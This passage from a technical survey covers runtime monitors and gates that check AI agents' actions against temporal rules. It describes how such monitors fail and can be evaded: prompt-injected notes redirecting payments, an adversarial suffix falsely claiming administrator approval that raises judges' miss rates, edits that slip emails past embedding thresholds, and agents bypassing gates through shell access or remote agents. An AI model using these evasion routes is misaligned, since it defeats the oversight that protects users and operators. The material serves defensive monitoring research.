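|---|---|---|
| The agent never pays an unknown payee | yes | no |
| The agent consults the transaction history at some point | no | yes |
| Every request eventually gets an answer | no | no |
| Requests get answers infinitely often | no | no |
| Every request gets an answer within two hours | yes | no |

A monitor can't decide the rule "every request eventually gets an answer" from a finite trace. However many requests are unanswered so far, the run satisfies the rule if only answers follow and violates it if only requests follow.

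A monitor also cannot decide the rule "requests get answers infinitely often", because a finite trace, however long, contains only finitely many answers and doesn't show whether there will be infinitely many. This rule differs from "every request gets an answer", because an agent that forever answers every second request and ignores the others satisfies the first rule but breaks the second.

Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace *ugly* if no finite continuation of it is good or bad, and they call a rule *monitorable* if it has no ugly prefixes. The payee rule is monitorable because the agent could break it at any time by paying a stranger. For the two rules about unlimited waiting, even the empty trace is ugly, so a monitor could never decide them. Non-monitorable rules are common in practice. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 temporal-logic formulas that other researchers had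 collected from real specifications, and 44 of them were non-monitorable.

Some liveness rules are monitorable. For example, the rule about consulting the history gets a verdict as soon as the agent consults it. But *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) observes that most liveness rules in the literature are not monitorable. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) show that all safety rules are monitorable, as are all *co-safety* rules, for which every satisfying run has a good prefix.

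Some monitorable rules belong to neither class. Bauer and colleagues give a formula that can be read as "the agent waits or retries until an answer arrives, or else it waits forever". An answer satisfies this rule, and doing anything other than waiting or retrying before an answer arrives violates it. An agent that retries forever also violates the rule, but a monitor can't detect this from any finite trace. "Monitorable" therefore means that a verdict always remains possible, even though some violations never produce one. Amjad and colleagues also discuss a weaker definition, which requires only that a rule have at least one good or bad prefix. This admits rules for which a verdict can become impossible partway through a run, such as "the second event is a confirmation, or the agent reports to the user infinitely often". If the second event is not a confirmation, the monitor will never reach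 a verdict. A rule's author would want to know that before deployment, which is a reason to prefer the stricter definition.

A deadline turns "every request eventually gets an answer" into a safety rule. With a limit of two hours, a request followed by two hours without an answer is a bad prefix, and a monitor with a clock can report it. Bauer and colleagues extend the three-valued verdict to a timed logic for such rules. An answer after three hours satisfies the original rule but violates the timed one, so an alarm now means that an answer is late, though it may still arrive. The rule's author has to choose a limit long enough to avoid alarms about slow but acceptable answers, but short enough to reveal promptly that the agent has dropped a request. The rule about infinitely many answers can similarly be changed to require at least one answer in every 24 hours.

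The end of a session can also serve as a deadline, if the log records it and the agent can't answer afterwards. An agent that runs continuously has no session end.

### Rules that compare several runs

*Non-interference* requires that what outsiders observe doesn't depend on secret data. For example, if an agent can read a salary file and email suppliers, changing only the salaries must not change the emails. Suppose the agent reads the file and then writes "Let's meet at three" to a supplier. Whether this breaks the rule depends on what the agent would have written if the salaries had been different. The email leaks a salary if an attacker planted an instruction to encode it in the meeting time, but leaks nothing if the agent would have proposed three o'clock anyway. The trace can be identical in both cases, so a monitor that reads only this trace can't give the right verdict in both.

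A *hyperproperty* is a condition on a set of runs, as distinct from a condition that each run meets or fails by itself. Two runs are enough to expose a violation of non-interference, so an operator could run the agent twice in a simulation, with different salaries and everything else the same, and compare the emails. If the language model samples its text at random, the emails may differ by chance, so the operator would have to fix the random choices as well. Even if the two emails match, a third set of salaries might still produce a different one.

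A live monitor usually has to enforce a stricter rule that it can decide from a single trace. With FORGE's labels, for example, it could block every external email that may depend on the salary file, including the harmless one about the meeting.

### What a monitor has to observe

The same argument applies to a single run if the monitor receives only part of each event. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, a system that connects several monitors to one agent and gives each its own filtered view of the events. A filter may remove a password or reduce an email to a yes-or-no label. Ferrando states exactly when a filter removes too much.

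Let $H$ be the set of finite traces that can occur in the deployment. For a trace $\tau$ in $H$, let $obs(\tau)$ be what remains after filtering and $b(\tau)$ the correct answer to the question that the monitor has to settle, such as whether $\tau$ is a bad prefix. An exact monitor is then a function $\hat b$ that computes the correct answer from the filtered trace alone, so that $b(\tau) = \hat b(obs(\tau))$ for every $\tau$ in $H$. Such a function exists if and only if

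$$\text{for all } \tau, \tau' \in H:\quad obs(\tau) = obs(\tau') \;\Rightarrow\; b(\tau) = b(\tau')$$

For the proof, suppose first that an exact monitor $\hat b$ exists. If two traces are the same after filtering, $\hat b$ gives the same output for both. That output is correct for both, so their correct answers are equal. Now suppose the condition holds. For each filtered trace $v$, choose any trace $\tau$ in $H$ that produces it and set $\hat b(v) = b(\tau)$. Any other choice would give the same value, because traces with the same filtered form have the same correct answer. So $\hat b$ is well defined and correct on all of $H$. When the condition holds, the filtered events therefore determine the answer, but the proof doesn't give a practical way to compute it.

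Ferrando tests the condition on an agent that responds to computer incidents. The agent may send a report about an incident only after someone has approved that incident's report. Consider two traces:

| | Full trace | Without incident identifiers | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching approval | approve A, report A | approve, report | allow |
| Approval for another incident | approve A, report B | approve, report | block |

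With the identifiers, the monitor keeps a separate state for each incident and blocks the report on B. Without them, the two traces are identical but need different answers, so no exact monitor exists, whatever its rule language. Ferrando ran seven scripted sequences containing six unsafe reporting requests and two safe ones. With the full view, the system blocked all six unsafe requests and released both safe ones. Without identifiers, it released one unsafe report. When the temporal monitor received only the events from the reporting tool's connection, it did not receive the approvals and blocked both safe reports. These eight requests don't measure how often such errors occur in practice, but one released unsafe report is enough to show that the filter fails the condition.

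A cautious operator could block every request whose filtered trace is ambiguous. This would stop the report on B, but also the approved report on A. The condition also depends on $H$. If each monitor handles only one incident, the second trace can't occur, so the operator can safely drop the identifiers. If the operator later lets the agent work on two incidents at once, they have to check the condition again.

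Dropping whole events can be just as harmful when a rule counts steps. In Ferrando's main example, an approval is valid for six steps. If an approval is eight steps old and the filter has removed three diagnostic events since it was given, the monitor counts five steps and allows the action. A learned predicate also fails the condition if its encoder gives the same vector to two emails that need different answers.

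### Stopping a run and editing it

A monitor that can decide a rule may still be unable to enforce it. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* describes automata that read a program's actions one at a time and stop the program if the next action would break the policy. Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise the main result, that such monitors can enforce only safety rules. This doesn't mean every safety rule is enforceable. Such a monitor can block a payment, but it can't stop time from passing, so when an answer is overdue it can only report the violation.

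An *edit automaton* is a monitor that can stop a program, suppress a single action while the program continues, or insert actions of its own (Walker, Bauer and Ligatti, 2003, *Edit Automata*). It could enforce the two-hour deadline by sending a standard reply shortly before time runs out, provided that a standard reply counts as an answer. It can also enforce some rules that aren't safety rules. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the example "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The automaton holds back each payment and releases it when the confirmation arrives. If no confirmation comes, the payment never happens, so the rule still holds.

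A monitor's powers depend on the action. Basin and colleagues distinguish actions that a monitor can control from actions that it can only observe. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) replaces these two categories with graded levels of control. Similarly, the software around an AI agent can hold a bank transfer but can only observe an incoming email. Delaying a tool call can also stall the agent, because the language model often needs the tool's answer to choose its next step. For example, if the monitor holds a payment until it is confirmed, but the agent asks for confirmation only after the bank has accepted the payment, neither step can happen.

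### What a gate in front of an agent can enforce

Ray studies a *gate*, a program that allows or blocks each action before it takes effect and can't postpone the decision. Ray also proves that gates that can replace one action with another enforce the same rules. Ray's example is an email and payments assistant with three rules: it must not send personal data to recipients outside an approved list, exceed a daily limit on transfers to any one recipient, or send anything after the user revokes access.

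The first theorem assumes that the gate receives the correct value of every predicate. A gate enforces a rule in Ray's sense if it never lets a bad prefix through, whatever the agent proposes, and leaves every compliant run unchanged. According to the theorem, if at least one run satisfies the rule, a deterministic gate can enforce it exactly when it is a safety rule and the gate has enough memory to recognise the bad prefixes. The memory in Ray's model consists of a finite set of states, a fixed number of stored data values and a table of counters. The daily limit needs one counter for each recipient and day, and the revocation rule needs one bit.

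If a rule is a safety rule and the memory suffices, the gate blocks any action that would complete a bad prefix. A gate can't enforce a rule that is not a safety rule, because some run violates the rule without having a bad prefix. At each step of this run, the actions so far are also the beginning of some compliant run, which the gate has to leave unchanged. The gate can't distinguish the two runs at that point, so it allows every step and therefore the whole violating run. For example, a gate can't enforce the rule about payments and confirmations. It must allow the payment because a confirmation may follow, and it can't take the payment back if none does. This limit doesn't apply to an operator who can queue payments, since the theorem assumes that the gate decides at once.

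The rule about personal data violates the theorem's main assumption, because only a fallible *judge*, such as a language model that scores each email, can evaluate it. For a single action, Ray uses a classic result of statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For a given share of violating actions that the gate may miss, there is a lowest achievable share of harmless actions that it blocks, and no combination or wrapper of judges working from the same information can do better. Small error rates accumulate over a run. If the agent proposes a violation at each of $H$ steps, and the gate misses each one independently with probability $\beta$, the probability that at least one gets through is

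$$1 - (1-\beta)^H$$

With a miss rate of 1 percent and 20 attempts, this is about 18 percent.

Another theorem shows how to choose a threshold for the judge's score so that the share of unsafe runs stays below a target $\delta$. The operator collects examples of violations and sets the threshold so that the expected miss rate per step is at most $\delta/H$. The guarantee holds on average over runs and calibration samples, and it requires that violations in use be statistically interchangeable with the collected ones. Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 35 of them attack goals. At a target of 5 percent, the threshold blocked every instruction for all 23 judges because the sample was too small. A method of this kind can't certify a miss rate below $1/(n+1)$ from $n$ violations, and half of the 35 attack goals gives a limit of just over 5 percent. At a target of 10 percent,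 a gate using Gemma-2-9B missed 1 percent of the attack goals but blocked 78 percent of the harmless instructions.

Attackers break the assumption that violations in use resemble the collected ones. If changing the text that the judge reads lets an attacker raise the miss rate by at most $\eta$ per step, Ray's bound on unsafe runs rises from $\delta$ to $\delta + H\eta$. In an experiment, Ray ended the attack goals with the same 16-token suffix, which claimed an administrator's approval. At a fixed threshold, the miss rates of 8 of the 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. If the miss rate rises by 20 points per step, the bound exceeds 100 percent after five steps and guarantees nothing. An operator can restore the guarantee by choosing a stricter threshold, but only after showing that no permitted change to the text raises the miss rate by $\delta/H$ or more, which a test of one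 suffix can't show.

Blocking an action also affects what the agent does next. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically without a gate and whose judges have identical error rates. In both, the first action may be a violation and the judge's score doesn't help determine whether it is, so a gate that must prevent every violation has to block it. One system then proposes a harmless action, while the other proposes a new action that may also be a violation, so the gate has to block that too. If each doubtful action is harmless half the time, the gate blocks an average of 0.5 harmless actions per run in the first system and 1 in the second. No amount of data from ungated runs can reveal this difference. Ray shows how to compute the best trade-off between safety and unnecessary blocking given a fully specified model of how the agent reacts, but nobody has such a model of a real agent.

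Ray also ran a live agent on 949 tasks with no gate, a strict gate and a lenient gate. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded. The strict gate reduced this to 4, but it blocked 78 percent of calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25 to 18 percent. The lenient gate blocked 12 percent of calls and let 30 attacks succeed, which is not a statistically significant improvement. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, the lenient gate prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only with the gate. Ray takes these 22 as proof that blocking changes the agent's later behaviour. This follows only if the agent would otherwise have acted the same way in both runs. An agent that samples its text at random can also fall for an attack in one run and not in the next.

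The last two theorems are about checking, before deployment, whether a set of rules can ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can answer this for every set of rules if the language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. A program can always find the answer, though it may take a long time, if counters only go up, rules compare them only with fixed numbers, and the parts of the rule set don't refer to one another's memory. Limits, quotas and revocation rules fit within these restrictions.

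### From a correct verdict to a prevented effect

A gate with a correct rule prevents harm only if the software around it cooperates. Ferrando sets out four premises for this. Let $L$ be the set of safe sequences of completed effects. It contains the empty sequence, and every beginning of a safe sequence is also safe. Let $u$ be the sequence of effects so far and $x$ the effect that the agent now requests. The premises are:

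1. Every effect passes through a held call.
2. The system handles decisions and effects one at a time, so that the gate checks $x$ against the actual $u$.
3. The gate rejects every $x$ for which $ux$ is not in $L$.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the gate, actually keeps the call from going ahead.

By induction, the sequence of completed effects then always stays in $L$. The empty sequence is in $L$. A blocked request leaves the sequence unchanged, and the gate releases a request only if the extended sequence $ux$ is also in $L$. Most of the difficulty is in making the premises true.

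The first premise fails if the agent has another way to act. An agent that can run shell commands may contact the bank's server directly, without calling `send_money`. An agent may also hand a task to a remote agent. The monitor can then hold the request to the remote agent, but not the tool calls that the remote agent makes.

Without the second premise, two requests that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. Suppose the daily limit is 1,000 dollars and the agent requests two payments of 600 dollars at the same time. If the gate checks both before either goes through, both checks use a spending total of zero and pass, and the agent spends 1,200 dollars. An ordered log doesn't prevent this. The gate has to check and release each payment as one indivisible step, or reserve the amount as soon as it approves the payment.

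The third premise covers the rule, the predicates and the filter. A judge that misses personal data violates this premise, and so does the filter that dropped the incident identifiers. The premise also requires the gate to reject in time, which an asynchronous monitor can't do.

The fourth premise is about the connection between the gate and the tool. AgenticRV can attach to a tool connection either to hold requests or only to observe them. If it only observes, the log may still contain an event labeled "before the call", but a rejection at that point doesn't stop the call. The premise also rules out a *fail-open* gate, which lets a call through when no verdict arrives by the deadline. A *fail-closed* gate, which blocks the call instead, satisfies the premise but also stops legitimate work whenever the monitor is slow or unavailable.

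The argument is about completed effects, so the monitor must not count a blocked attempt as one. Suppose the gate blocks a payment of 600 dollars to an unknown payee. If the monitor adds the amount to the day's total anyway, it will later refuse a legitimate payment of 500 dollars because the total would exceed the limit of 1,000. Counting blocked attempts can also make the monitor too permissive. If a rule requires a backup before a deletion and the gate blocks the backup, a monitor that counts the attempt as a backup will allow the agent to delete the only copy. The monitor in Ferrando's example therefore counts approvals and checkpoints (saved copies of the system's state) only once they complete successfully, but checks repairs and reports when the agent requests them.

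The attempt still belongs in the log, because it happened and may be evidence of an attack. But a rule about attempts, such as "The agent never requests an unapproved repair", has a bad prefix as soon as the agent makes one such request, even if the gate blocks the repair. If the gate blocks whenever this rule is violated, it will refuse every later request, including requests for approved repairs. An operator may want this for a task that should end at the first offence. To let the agent recover, the gate should instead check whether the current request is permissible given the effects completed so far, while a separate monitor records attempts. Ferrando warns against resetting the monitor after each rejection as a shortcut, because a reset also erases approvals and revocations. The gate might then refuse a repair that someone has approved, or allow an email after the user has revoked access.

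## Using embeddings and classifiers as conditions in a rule

A learned predicate, such as one that recognises emails announcing new bank details, is sometimes wrong. The harm from an error depends on where the predicate appears in the rule, so an engineer has to consider the rule when choosing the model and its threshold.

### Conditions defined by example images

Kapoor and colleagues define conditions by example in a language they call Embedding Temporal Logic. An embedding predicate has five parts: a set $Z$ of target embeddings, a distance $d$ between embeddings, an aggregation operator $a$ such as the minimum, a threshold $\epsilon$, and a comparison such as "at most". For each new camera image, the monitor computes the embedding $z$, measures its distance to every target and combines the distances into one number:

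$$\delta(z) = a\bigl(\{\,d(z,g) \mid g \in Z\,\}\bigr)$$

The predicate is true under the comparison "at most" if $\delta(z) \le \epsilon$. If $a$ is the minimum, the image has to resemble at least one target, which suits a condition that can look different from one run to the next. If $a$ is the maximum, the image has to resemble all of them. Under "at least", the predicate is true of images that are far enough from the targets.

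The temporal operators work as in other temporal logics, but they also produce a margin. For an "at most" predicate, the margin is $\epsilon - \delta(z)$, which is negative when the predicate is false. The margin of an "always" rule is the smallest margin at any step, and the margin of an "eventually" rule is the largest.

In the paper's worked example, the targets show a gripper that hasn't grasped an object, and the rule is that this must always be so. The threshold is 0.409:

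| Step | Distance to nearest target | Margin | Predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.327 | 0.082 | true |
| 2 | 0.374 | 0.035 | true |
| 3 | 0.403 | 0.006 | true |
| 4 | 0.427 | −0.018 | false |

The fourth image shows the object in the gripper, and the rule fails there with a margin of −0.018. Kapoor and colleagues report −0.019, a difference that rounding the distances would explain. The margin is a distance between vectors and can't be converted to centimetres or a probability.

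Their monitor returns +1 or −1 after every step and has no value for "not yet decided". For an "always" rule, −1 is a final violation. For "eventually reach the goal", the monitor returns −1 from the first step until the robot arrives, so an alarm triggered by −1 would go off at the start of every run.

The distances also depend on the encoder. An encoder trained on single images has no information about motion, so it may produce similar embeddings for a gripper approaching an object and one that has just released it. A world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change from past states and actions, can supply some of this context. Kapoor and colleagues suggest using cosine distance, which is based on the angle between vectors, for encoders trained to tell matching from non-matching pairs, and Euclidean distance for those trained to reconstruct images.

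### Choosing the threshold

A threshold that is too small misses real instances of the condition, and one that is too large accepts things that don't meet it. Kapoor and colleagues describe two ways to set the threshold, both of which need recorded runs labeled with the correct answer for every frame.

One method picks the threshold with the best F1 score. *Precision* is the share of frames marked true that really meet the condition, and *recall* is the share of frames meeting the condition that the predicate marks true. F1 combines them. If TP counts correct detections, FP false detections and FN misses, then

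$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

This score penalises a false detection exactly as much as a miss, and the method gives no guarantee for future runs.

The other method uses *conformal prediction*, which turns a sample of past errors into a bound on a future one:

1. Record $n$ runs and label every frame.
2. In each run, find the frame that meets the condition but lies farthest from the target. Its distance is the run's score, because any smaller threshold would miss that frame.
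3. Sort the $n$ scores.
4. Choose a tolerated error $\alpha$ and use the $k$-th smallest score as the threshold, where $k = \lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$.

With 40 runs and $\alpha$ at 10 percent, $k$ is 37. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the predicate will detect every frame that meets the condition in a new run.

The proof assumes that the runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new run's score is then equally likely to have any of the 41 ranks among the old and new scores. It therefore has at least a 37/41 chance, or about 90 percent, of not exceeding the 37th smallest old score. If it doesn't exceed that score, all of the new run's positive frames lie within the threshold. The method needs at least 9 runs for an $\alpha$ of 10 percent and 99 runs for 1 percent, because with fewer runs $k$ is larger than $n$.

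Each run contributes one score, so the guarantee covers a whole run of any length, provided the calibration runs represent runs of that length. Ray similarly argues that calibrating certificates for gates on whole runs removes the need to divide the permitted error by the number of steps.

The guarantee doesn't limit false detections, so even a threshold that accepted every image would satisfy it. It is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set of 40 runs may do worse. It covers only the frames in which the predicate should be true, which in the gripper example are the frames without a grasp. Calibration therefore limits false alarms, but the monitor can still miss a grasp that looks much like an empty gripper. An engineer who wants to limit missed grasps should use pictures of grasps as targets and write the rule as "never close to these".

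Exchangeability fails when the new run doesn't come from the same source as the old ones. A new camera, different lighting or an updated encoder can shift all the distances, and the engineer then has to collect new runs and recalibrate. An attacker also breaks the assumption, as with Ray's judges. Someone who can test emails against the encoder can rewrite a message until its embedding falls just outside the threshold, and can do the same again after recalibration.

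### Results on robots

Kapoor and colleagues first tested the predicates on a simulated car that moves at constant speed on a plane. The simulator provides the car's position, which gives the correct answer for every frame. They generated 100 runs and used 40 percent of the data for calibration. For "the car is at the top-right goal", the threshold that maximized F1 gave a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.83, and the predicate agreed with the simulator on 98.6 percent of frames. Together, these figures imply that the car was at the goal in only about 5 percent of frames, so a predicate that was always false would have agreed with the simulator on about 95 percent.

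With $\alpha$ at 10 percent, the conformal threshold raised recall for this goal to 0.93 and lowered precision to 0.79. For the zone around an obstacle, recall fell slightly instead, from 0.94 to 0.92. This can happen because conformal calibration targets a chosen level of recall, which can be lower than what another threshold achieves. The monitor also judged the rule "reach the first goal, then the second" correctly in every test run, but this rule tolerates missed frames because it needs only one detected frame at each goal.

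The next tests used simulated robot arms that stack blocks, sort them by colour, or pick up an object and place it. The two baselines, PCA-kmeans and logpZO, learn what embeddings look like in successful runs and flag images that differ, without a target image for any particular condition. The table gives F1 scores:

| Method | Stacking | Sorting | Pick and place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
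| PCA-kmeans | 0.852 | 0.585 | 0.815 | 0.751 |
| logpZO | 0.844 | 0.534 | 0.992 | 0.790 |
| Embedding predicates, F1-optimal | 0.897 | 0.593 | 0.961 | 0.817 |
| Embedding predicates, conformal | 0.887 | 0.556 | 0.923 | 0.789 |

The embedding predicates have a small lead on average, but it disappears with the conformal threshold. Every method did badly at sorting.

Kapoor and colleagues tested their embedding predicates on five multi-step recordings of real robots from DROID, a collection of robot demonstrations. They compared the predicates with Qwen2-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. The embedding predicates reached a mean F1 of 0.813, compared with 0.390 for Qwen2-VL, and found the correct order of steps in four recordings, compared with two. Qwen2-VL scored higher on the longest task, which had four phases. The comparison doesn't show that embedding distances beat current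 vision-language models, because it used only five recordings, the encoder came from a model trained on DROID itself, and the baseline is a small model from 2024.

A further test on DROID shows that a rule can give the right result even when one of its predicates is useless. The test used 25 recordings in which the robot grasps something and then releases it, 10 for calibration and 15 for evaluation. The "release" predicate had a recall of 1.00 but a precision of 0.162, and it agreed with the correct answer on 16.3 percent of frames. These figures are possible only if the predicate was true in almost every frame. Kapoor and colleagues explain that a robot approaching with an open gripper looks like one that has just released something. The monitor still got the order "grasp, then release" right in all the recordings, because they all contained that sequence and an always-true "release" satisfies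 the second half of the rule.

### Similar invoices, different payees

Text poses a corresponding difficulty, since a small edit can change everything that matters. In *What Counts as the Same Task?*, Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026) measured this with tasks about email, payments, calendars and access rights, to learn which edits leave a test task unchanged. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice from A. The task stays the same if an attacker adds a note telling the agent to pay B, because the correct payee is still A. Changing the invoice's trusted payee field from A to B makes it a different task.

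They embedded the original and edited records with four text encoders and set each distance threshold so that 95 percent of harmless edits in the development set fell within it. On 64 test tasks, the thresholds accepted 75 to 100 percent of the edits that changed the task, such as a swapped payee, but rejected 24 to 45 percent of the hostile notes that left the task unchanged. Adding a note moves an invoice's embedding further than replacing the payee does.

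A monitor would have the same problem if it used embedding distance to decide whether an invoice matches the one the user approved. No threshold can fix this if the wrong invoice is closer to the approved one than the right invoice is. Shahriyar and colleagues instead compare the account, amount, currency and record number with those in a trusted record. Embedding distance is better suited to questions about the general subject of a text, where the answer doesn't depend on any single field.

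### Classifiers, judges and fixed extractors

A classifier trained on labelled examples can learn which details matter, including small ones, but an engineer has to repeat the labelling for every new condition. Kapoor and colleagues also object that each additional classifier adds its own calibration errors and may fail outside the setting it was trained for.

Given a written description of a new condition, a language model can judge whether it holds. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) compare two ways of using a language model. The model can read a whole log and decide whether the agent broke a rule, or it can label single events while a temporal-logic engine handles their order. One of their rules is that a valid invoice must eventually be paid, whether immediately or months later. In controlled experiments, language models became less accurate at judging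 such rules as the relevant events moved further apart and as the number of rules and conditions grew. Even small models that only labelled events for the engine did as well as or better than frontier models that judged the whole log. TemporalGuard, which *SoK* describes, divides the work the same way for conversations. It turns messages into yes-or-no propositions and checks past-time rules over them. The model can still mislabel events, in which case the engine computes its verdict from the wrong labels.

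Ray tested 23 judges on AgentDojo instructions. Depending on the judge, a randomly chosen attack goal got a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless instruction 66 to 86 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The number of parameters didn't reliably predict how well a judge did.

Ray also tested whether judges use the source of an instruction. For each of 123 AgentDojo tasks, the judge received the same call and instruction twice, once with the instruction coming from the user and once with it in text returned by a tool. A judge that uses only the wording can't distinguish the two versions. A model with 0.5 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised, tool-returned version as riskier in 50 percent of pairs, a 3-billion model in 56 percent and a 7-billion model in 97 percent. The software already records the source, so a rule can check it exactly without the judge.

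Fixed extractors don't use trained models. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses small Python functions that read a tool's arguments and the state of a database. In *LogicGuard*, Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025) wrote conditions such as "the agent has a wooden pickaxe" by hand for an agent that plays Minecraft. For a collection of household tasks, they generated the conditions automatically, starting with the variables in the goals and safety rules and adding others that changed during trial runs. These extractors can be exact if the software stores the relevant state, but a programmer can still choose the wrong field or pattern.

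Keyword typing is the simplest extractor for agents. Kekatos and colleagues assigned tools to classes by searching their names for substrings such as "delete" or "transfer", then compared the results with 54 names that they had labelled by hand:

| Class of tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes or cancels something | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Disables a protection | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Moves money | 1.00 | 0.78 |
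| Sends data out | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Operates a device or changes settings | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| All classes together | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Even with these respectable scores, a tool name that the typing misses is missed in every run. The typing overlooked two of the six tools that send data out, so a rule about exports would never have fired on either. Using the hand-made labels raised detection of successful AgentDojo attacks from 70.1 to 79.9 percent. But better predicates can't make up for a rule that forbids ordinary work, and the benign firing rate also rose, from 29.3 to 43.9 percent, because the rules were broad and legitimate tasks use these tools too.

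Keyword matching gives less stable results on free text. A loose keyword search of the user messages in the 483 STAC attack chains found approvals in 70 chains, and a stricter search found them in 39. An approval could permit the harmful step only if it came before that step, which happened in only three chains.

### How a wrong answer passes through a rule

One bad predicate can make a monitor miss many attacks. Kekatos and colleagues found such a bug in how they assigned types to tool calls. Their list of words for approvals included "ack", for "acknowledge", which also matched the end of "slack" in `invite_user_to_slack` and `remove_user_from_slack`. The agents had called these two tools 595 times, and each call counted as an approval that kept the rules from firing for the rest of its run. After they fixed the bug, detection of successful attacks in the Slack tasks rose from 40.3 to 63.9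 percent.

The size of such effects follows from the update equations for temporal operators. Take the rule "the agent never sends personal data", and suppose a judge wrongly flags each harmless event with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others. False alarms add up over a run of $n$ events as misses do in Ray's formula, so the monitor fires on harmless runs at a rate of

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^n$$

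If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless events ($\alpha = 0.01$) and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of 100 harmless events is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63 percent. To lower that chance to 5 percent, the engineer would need a judge that wrongly flags only about 1 harmless event in 2,000.

Now take the rule "the agent may pay only if the user has approved at some point". A wrong "approved" at any earlier event opens the gate, and later correct answers can't close it again, because the update equation for "once" joins the old value to the new one with "or". If each event has a probability $q$ of producing this error, the gate is wrongly open after $k$ events with probability

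$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

If $q$ is 0.5 percent, the probability of at least one false approval is 18 percent after 40 events and 39 percent after 100. The longer an agent works without approval, the more likely it is that the record wrongly shows one.

The time for which a wrong answer matters depends on the operator:

| Condition | Wrong answer | How long it matters |
|---|---|---|
| never $p$ | $p$ wrongly true | the "violated" verdict is final |
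| once $p$ | $p$ wrongly true | for the rest of the run |
| $q$ since $p$ | $p$ wrongly true | until $q$ is next false |
| $p$ within the last $w$ events | $p$ wrongly true | for $w$ events |

A time limit on approvals is therefore useful even if old approvals are harmless in themselves. If only the last 10 events count, the chance that the gate is wrongly open at any given moment stays at about 5 percent, no matter how long the run lasts.

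The errors of several predicates combine. Suppose another model recognises payments and misses each with probability $\beta$. The monitor detects an unapproved payment only if it recognises the payment and has recorded no false approval. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is $(1-\beta)(1-q)^k$. With $\beta$ at 5 percent and the earlier figures for approvals, this is $0.95 \times 0.82$, or 78 percent. The monitor therefore misses about 22 percent of violations, although one predicate has a recall of 95 percent and the other is wrong once in 200 events.

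### Errors that occur together

A model's errors are rarely independent. All the emails in a thread may end with the same signature, and neighbouring camera frames share the same glare. If the model misclassifies one, it is likely to misclassify the next.

If errors may be dependent, the probability of at least one error in $n$ events is only known to lie between $\alpha$ and $n\alpha$ (or 1, if $n\alpha$ is larger). For 100 events and a 1 percent error rate, the share of harmless runs with an alarm could be anything from 1 to 100 percent. At the low end, the judge errs on every event in 1 run out of 100 and on none in the others. The average is still one false alarm per run, but the alarms all fall on a few users. The error rate per event therefore doesn't determine the benign firing rate, so an operator has to measure it on whole runs.

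Correlated errors also limit the benefit of a second judge. Suppose a gate blocks a call if either of two judges flags it, and each judge misses 10 percent of violations. If their errors were independent, both would miss 1 percent. Without independence, the bounds Ray applies to such gates allow anything from 0 to 10 percent. If each judge also wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless calls, the gate blocks between 5 and 10 percent of them, so adding the second judge can't reduce unnecessary blocking and may not reduce misses either. An attacker pushes the error rates towards the high end of these ranges. In Ray's suffix experiment, one sentence raised the miss rates of eight judges.

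For measurable quantities, a monitor can postpone the yes-or-no decision. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate from images how far a quantity, such as the clearance to a pedestrian, is from its limit. Conformal prediction then gives an error margin $c$. Suppose the estimates at three moments are 3.0, 2.2 and 2.6 metres and $c$ is 0.5 metres. The smallest true clearance is then at least 1.7 metres, if no estimate was too high by more than $c$.

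This also works for longer formulas, because they combine values only by taking minima and maxima. If every input is at most $c$ too high, so is the result. One calibration therefore works for every rule that joins the calibrated conditions with "and" and "or". Accumulated error is still a problem, because $c$ has to be large enough for the worst error in a run. On a simulated crossing, estimating only the current values and combining them over time gave tighter bounds for short windows, while estimating the result for the whole window directly gave bounds up to four times tighter for long windows.

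Hoxha and colleagues also distinguish a guarantee that holds at all moments of a run from a weaker one that holds at a randomly chosen moment. At 95 percent, the weaker guarantee would still allow an average of five wrong bounds in a run of 100 steps, so it isn't enough for an "always" rule. They describe Embedding Temporal Logic as lacking certified coverage bounds. Kapoor and colleagues do prove a bound on the misses of a single predicate, but not on the verdict of a whole rule. The numerical method needs measured values for training, and a condition such as "the user approved" has none. Probabilistic logic is another way to carry uncertainty through a rule.

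### Designing rules around the errors

A predicate in a rule can be *forbidding*, if its being true can only bring the monitor closer to firing ("this email contains personal data"), or *permitting*, if its being true can only keep the monitor from firing ("the user approved"). The dangerous errors are missing a forbidding predicate and falsely detecting a permitting one, so the two types need different thresholds even if they use the same encoder.

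The conformal threshold of Kapoor and colleagues limits misses, so it suits forbidding predicates. Used for approvals, it would accept nearly every real one but also many false ones. An engineer can reverse the method to limit false approvals. For each of $n$ runs without an approval, the engineer records the smallest distance from any message to the examples of approvals. The threshold is the $\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor$-th smallest of these distances, and the monitor accepts only messages that are strictly closer. By the same argument about ranks, the probability that the monitor accepts any message in a new run without an approval is then at most $\alpha$. With 40 runs and an $\alpha$ of 10 percent, the threshold is the fourth-smallest distance. The monitor will reject some real approvals, and the agent then has to ask the user again.

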